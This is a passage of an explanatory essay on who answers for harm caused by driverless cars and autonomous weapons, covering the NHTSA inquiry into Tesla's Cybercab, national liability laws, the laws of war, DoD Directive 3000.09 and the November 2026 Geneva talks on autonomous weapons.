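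American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting those standards, and no federal agency approves a model before it goes on sale. Tesla certified the Cybercab this way, although it has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On 3 September 2026, the day the car began commercial service in Austin, NHTSA opened an inquiry into an estimated 1,000 Cybercabs. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the agency will examine the data Tesla relied on and how far its certification depended on deciding that certain standards don't apply to the car.

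A manufacturer whose vehicles don't meet the standards can ask for an exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of engineering, has said the Cybercab isn't subject to that limit, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, doesn't see how the car could comply under any reasonable reading of the standards.

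Tesla's position has some basis, because in 2022 NHTSA rewrote its rules on protecting occupants to allow for cars without manual controls. The inquiry has to establish whether the other standards also allow for such cars. It concerns the car's equipment and Tesla's reading of the rules, so a finding in Tesla's favour wouldn't show that the software drives safely. A finding against Tesla could lead to a recall, and in many states a breach of a safety standard also helps to prove negligence.

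### How different laws assign responsibility

Other jurisdictions have tried to settle in advance who answers when no human is driving.

| Law | Who answers, and for what | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company authorised for the system answers for how it drives | Passed in May 2024; full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |
| German Road Traffic Act | The vehicle's keeper compensates the injured, without proof of fault | Rules for driverless cars in force since July 2021 |
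| California's AB 1777 | The manufacturer receives notices of traffic violations | Police powers in effect since 1 July 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, including a software maker, pays for harm from defects | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| UN regulation on automated driving | The manufacturer has to demonstrate safety; the rules don't settle compensation | Adopted in June 2026; not yet in force |
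| US SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | The manufacturer would have to prepare a safety case | Pending in Congress |

The pedestrian with the broken leg would find it easiest to claim in Germany. She would have to prove that the car injured her, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The keeper, normally the company running the robotaxi, can escape liability only in narrow cases such as force majeure. Its liability for deaths and injuries is capped at €10 million per accident when the car was driving itself, twice the usual limit. The keeper or its insurer can then try to recover the money from the software maker.

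German law also requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the driving system or approve a manoeuvre from outside the vehicle. The supervisor could become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over, but the keeper's insurance must cover them too. The keeper must store specified driving data and give it to the federal motor transport authority on request, so the company can't legally be the only one with access to the record.

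Britain separates compensation from punishment. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays someone injured by a car that was driving itself and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 Act protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives, and requires a licensed operator to take on duties for a car with nobody in charge inside. Regulators will be able to fine the authorised company or suspend its authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold or misstate safety information, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured. This goes further than the fines Cruise paid.

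Police in California used to have no driver to ticket when a driverless car committed a moving violation. State law now lets them issue a notice to the manufacturer, which has to pass it on to the DMV. The notice carries no automatic fine, so its effect depends on whether the DMV uses it to restrict the company's permit.

The EU directive deals most directly with the problem of proof. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects that its later updates introduce. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely. Under these rules, the missing file in a case like Benavides could have counted against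 Tesla from the beginning. Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and cars already on the market stay under the older rules.

The UN regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, monitor their vehicles in use and store data about automated driving. A regulation of this type takes effect no sooner than six months after the UN notifies governments. The United States isn't party to the agreement behind the regulation and keeps its system of self-certification.

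The American bill would raise the limit on exempted vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 a year, which would matter to Tesla if it loses the argument over the Cybercab. Injury claims would still fall mostly under state law. To win damages in court in most states, the pedestrian would have to identify the right defendant and prove carelessness or a defect. The company could also settle first, as Cruise did.

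## Who answers for harm in war

The relatives of the three people who died in Zaporizhzhia could sue Russia in a Ukrainian court, because Ukraine's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that state immunity doesn't protect Russia from such claims, but they would have little chance of collecting any money. Unlike the pedestrian with the broken leg, they would also have to deal with the laws of war, which permit some attacks that kill civilians, so a death alone doesn't prove that anyone broke the law.

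### What an attacker has to check

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) contains the main rules. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States is not, but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

- Distinction: attack only fighters and military objects, and treat a person as a civilian if in doubt.
- Proportionality: don't attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
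- Precautions: do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

The protocol places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These are people, and they keep the duty even when software picks the target.

Suppose a captain orders a crew to launch a drone that will search a 2 km square beside a town for army lorries. It hits a baker's van and kills the driver. Nobody could have checked the van before launch, because nobody knew the drone would come across it. But the captain could have found out how much civilian traffic uses the square, how often the detector mistakes vans for army lorries, and whether a drone with a pilot could have done the job.

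Whether that is enough depends partly on what counts as an "attack". If the launch and the search form one attack, the captain can weigh the expected harm for the whole square in advance. If each strike is a separate attack, somebody should have weighed the harm to the people around the van, and nobody did. The first reading is easier to defend when the search is short and covers a small area. If the drone searched a whole district for several hours, the captain's estimate would have little to do with the scene it finds.

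States that are party to the protocol must also determine whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. A drone's airframe may stay the same for years while its developers replace its AI model or add a type of object for it to recognize. A review done before such a change is weak evidence about whether the updated drone would be lawful to use.

### State, individual and command responsibility

A state answers for everything the members of its armed forces do. The captain and the crew belong to those forces, so the driver's family would have to show that the launch broke a rule, but not who or what chose the van. If the captain took every feasible precaution and the detector failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, the state may owe them nothing.

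In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons even if nobody was at fault, much as the keeper of a driverless car does in Germany. No treaty requires this yet. A family with a good claim also needs a court that can hear it. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and Russia has been outside the European human rights system since 2022.

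Individual criminal responsibility depends on what a person intended and knew. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), it is a war crime to attack civilians intentionally, or to launch an attack knowing it will cause them clearly excessive harm. The captain meant to destroy a lorry. The ICC also treats a result as intended if the person knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events, which is a high standard. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower standard in 2003, accepting recklessness in a case about the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo.

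Probabilities complicate this. In the earlier example with 2 military and 200 civilian vehicles, a drone that attacks the first vehicle it flags hits a civilian one about 45% of the time. A captain who sends one drone doesn't know that it will hit a civilian vehicle. If he sends ten drones, each to a separate area like this one, the chance that at least one hits a civilian vehicle is 99.7%. But near-certainty over many launches can't be enough for a crime, because 500 drones with an error rate of only 1% would produce almost the same figure, 99.3%. A court would have to consider what the captain could expect from each launch and what he hoped to gain by it.

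Command responsibility makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A drone can't commit a crime, so if its crew didn't commit one either, their commander isn't liable under this rule. In June 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for Sergei Shoigu, Russia's former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, its chief of the general staff, over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid. The grounds included failure to control their forces. Prosecutors in that case can argue that a crime was committed because a person chose each power station as a target.

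The outcome for the baker's van therefore depends on what the people involved knew.

| What the army knew before launch | The state | The captain | A general who knew the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square seemed empty, and the detector had done well in tests | Probably broke no rule | No crime | No crime |
| Nobody had tested the detector on civilian vans | Probably failed to take precautions | Careless, but probably not a war criminal | Careless, but probably not a war criminal |
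| Tests showed that most selections on busy roads were civilian | Broke the rules | Possibly a war criminal | Possibly liable if he let the launches continue |

The case in the middle row is the most troubling, because an army can stay there by not running the tests. A national military code could address this by punishing careless launches.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the difficulty is more basic than missing offences. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly blame someone for what a machine does only if they could predict and control its behaviour. With an ordinary machine, the maker answers if it malfunctions in normal use, and the operator answers for misusing it. A machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour, so neither can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines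 or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and considered three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned the army of the system's limits, and the more autonomous it is, the less its choices reflect their instructions.
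- The commander ordered the mission but did not determine which target the machine would choose, so Sparrow thought it unfair to blame him for the choice.
- The machine can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow held that an army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes, and concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

Today's attack drones fit these arguments only in part. A detector such as YOLOv5 doesn't learn in flight, so its developers can test the finished model on thousands of pictures before launch, which is impossible with a machine that keeps changing. They still can't predict which van it will misjudge. Sparrow had in mind a machine with something like its own reasons for acting, which a program that compares a confidence score with a threshold of 0.8 doesn't have.

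The usual reply is that the person who launches the weapon answers for it. An artillery officer doesn't know where each shell will land, but he knows how widely they scatter, and we blame him if he fires them at a crowded street. Likewise, the captain can answer for sending a drone with a known error rate to a place full of vans. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a related case in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) by comparing military robots with other engineered products. Somebody sets a tolerable failure rate, others have to meet it, and people are to blame if they set it badly or fail to meet it.

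This reply works if the army has measured the detector's error rate and told its crews. A lieutenant who has never seen test results can't make the artillery officer's judgement. Blaming only him would put him in Elish's "moral crumple zone", while the people who bought an untested detector escaped blame. A second reply is that the state compensates victims no matter who is to blame. This doesn't solve the problem, because the money comes from taxpayers, and an officer who expects no personal consequences has less reason to ask for the test results.

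### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It is the demand that a person understand and influence a use of force enough to answer for it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the demand into two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

- Tracking: the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those people would hold fire because of a school bus, the system has to hold fire too.
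- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

| Case | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with working video | Met, if the pilot can see enough | Met: the pilot |
| Last-mile guidance after the link fails | Met only until lock-on; the drone can't respond to a surrender | Met: the pilot who locked on |
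| Drone that selects its own target in a town | Not met: it responds to shapes, not to people sheltering nearby | Met only if someone knew how often it errs |
| Officer who approves a computer's target list in seconds | Doubtful | Met only if the officer understands how the software ranks targets |

The conditions don't require a person to approve each strike, and such approval doesn't guarantee that a system meets them. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, goes further and calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument". In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, he argues that operators are under almost constant pressure to defer to the speed and authority of the AI. That pressure is a good reason to doubt the officer with the list, but it applies less to a pilot who finds the target himself.

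United States policy uses a different phrase, requiring weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgement in advance, by deciding to send a drone into a certain area for 20 minutes, even if nobody can control what it does there. American officials have defended the word "appropriate" as flexible, because a person has less time to act when a gun is protecting a ship from missiles than when a drone is looking for lorries to attack.

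Because of that flexibility, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell when a weapon fails to meet the standard. The Pentagon introduced the phrase in 2012 and kept it in 2023, again without explaining it, as the Arms Control Association pointed out. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity.

### Directive 3000.09

The phrase comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the same words as the Red Cross and sets conditions for building and using one. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each target, though people often say it does one or the other.

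Under the policy, testers have to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. People who authorise, direct or operate it must follow the laws of war, which supports the view that whoever launches the weapon is responsible. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this requirement when there is an urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks are exempt from the senior review.

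The policy covers only the Defense Department. The CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad, doesn't have to follow it, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes.

The first version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) prohibited uncrewed "semi-autonomous" weapons that lost their communications link from attacking any target an authorised operator hadn't already selected. A drone with last-mile guidance could continue towards the vehicle its pilot had marked, but a semi-autonomous drone couldn't start searching for a new one. The rule didn't apply to weapons that the Pentagon had approved as autonomous, which are designed to choose targets without an operator.

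For these, the 2023 version has a more general safeguard. A weapon that can't complete its attack within the intended time and area must stop or ask an operator for new instructions. If jamming has cut the link, it can't ask, so it must stop. The safeguard wouldn't have helped the baker, because the van was inside the square.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected in a letter to Hegseth that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might deliberately trick hastily fielded weapons into causing an incident on an ally's territory, since American forces could then lose their bases there. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s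 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that the definitions need a more modest update.

No revision of the 2023 rules seems to have been published by early December. The Pentagon moved faster on organisation, and on 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a later memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it. The 2023 rules still apply to any weapons the new command buys before the update.

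### The Geneva conference of November 2026

For over a decade, governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and landmines. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal.

By autumn 2026 most governments wanted to move on to a treaty. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews. The Assembly decides by majority vote, but its resolutions don't oblige states to negotiate. A group of 50 states led by Ireland also proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

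The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules and wanted a treaty within a year. A clear majority of the states present supported a deadline of 2028.

Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. It delayed the start of the conference by demanding limits on the participation of the European Union and campaign groups, according to The Insider. The United States preferred to let each state set its own controls. In September, the US and Russian delegations had removed a draft's requirement that a person check targets picked by AI before a strike, RBC-Ukraine reports.

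RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian, also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany had signed the October call for a negotiating mandate, so either their position had changed or it was more complicated than the list suggests.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the text shrank during the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

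| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
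| Saturday, about 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly rejected the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The final mandate gives a group of government experts two years to write the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak, the conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate.

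Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate". The previous mandate, from 2023, had asked experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding its nature. The new one asks for the instrument itself, a small step forward, but Russia or the United States can still veto it.

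States that want binding rules could negotiate them elsewhere, as others did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says 15 months can be enough to negotiate a treaty. But Russia and the United States never joined either treaty, and several of Russia's neighbours announced in 2025 that they would leave the mine ban because they feared an invasion.

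### Ukraine's case and the Red Cross's

Ukraine has a strong reason to resist limits on autonomous drones. Russia invaded it, has more soldiers, and already uses drones that appear to choose their own targets. Hoskins, despite his doubts about human control, says that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". If Ukraine obeyed a ban that Russia ignored, jamming would still stop Ukrainian drones but not Russian ones.

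Ukraine's official position is more cautious than that. The government-supported UNITED24 Media reports that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. It also reports that the country has no official policy on autonomous weapons. The tests in Crimea suggest that any ban leaves room for trials. RBC-Ukraine reports that Ukraine was among the states in Geneva that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one.

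The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The last-mile guidance Ukraine uses falls outside its definition of an autonomous weapon, because a pilot has already chosen the target. Under its proposal, a drone that hunts tanks in open country could be lawful within limits on area and time, but the quadcopters used near Bakhmut would not be. Their engineer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that "everything it sees will be killed", and the crew had to fly other drones in afterwards to find out what the quadcopters had hit.

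The disagreement is therefore smaller than the slogans suggest. But a Ukrainian commander might still want a drone that attacks infantry beyond the jammers, and the Red Cross would prohibit it because detectors are poor at recognising surrender and wounds. That weakness remains even though Ukraine's cause is just. A ban would also protect Ukrainian soldiers and civilians, if Russia complied.

### Whether anyone could check compliance

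Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but they can't tell from the outside whether a drone's software needs a pilot's approval to strike. An army could also pass an inspection and install different software the next day. Hindustan Times concludes that enforcement would probably depend on data from wreckage, which investigators get only after a strike and can't read if the army has encrypted it.

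A ban on targeting people would be easier to check than a requirement for "meaningful human control". If a recovered drone's target list included the label "soldier", that would be evidence of a violation. Checking for meaningful human control would require finding out what an officer knew before launch, which the drone wouldn't show.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Armies would record their attacks and deposit a hash of each record, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The records themselves could stay secret until an investigation. Before launching a drone with no radio, an army could deposit the hash of a file containing the model, the search area, the target list and the name of the officer who approved them. Investigators could later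 compare the file with the wreckage. An army could use a false file, but it would risk exposure each time a drone failed to explode.

Such a record would also help decide who answers for the baker's death, because it would show what the captain had approved. No state has to keep one. Russia would be unlikely to hand over its files during a war, and a treaty that relies on goodwill can fail badly. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspections, and secretly ran a huge programme to make them.
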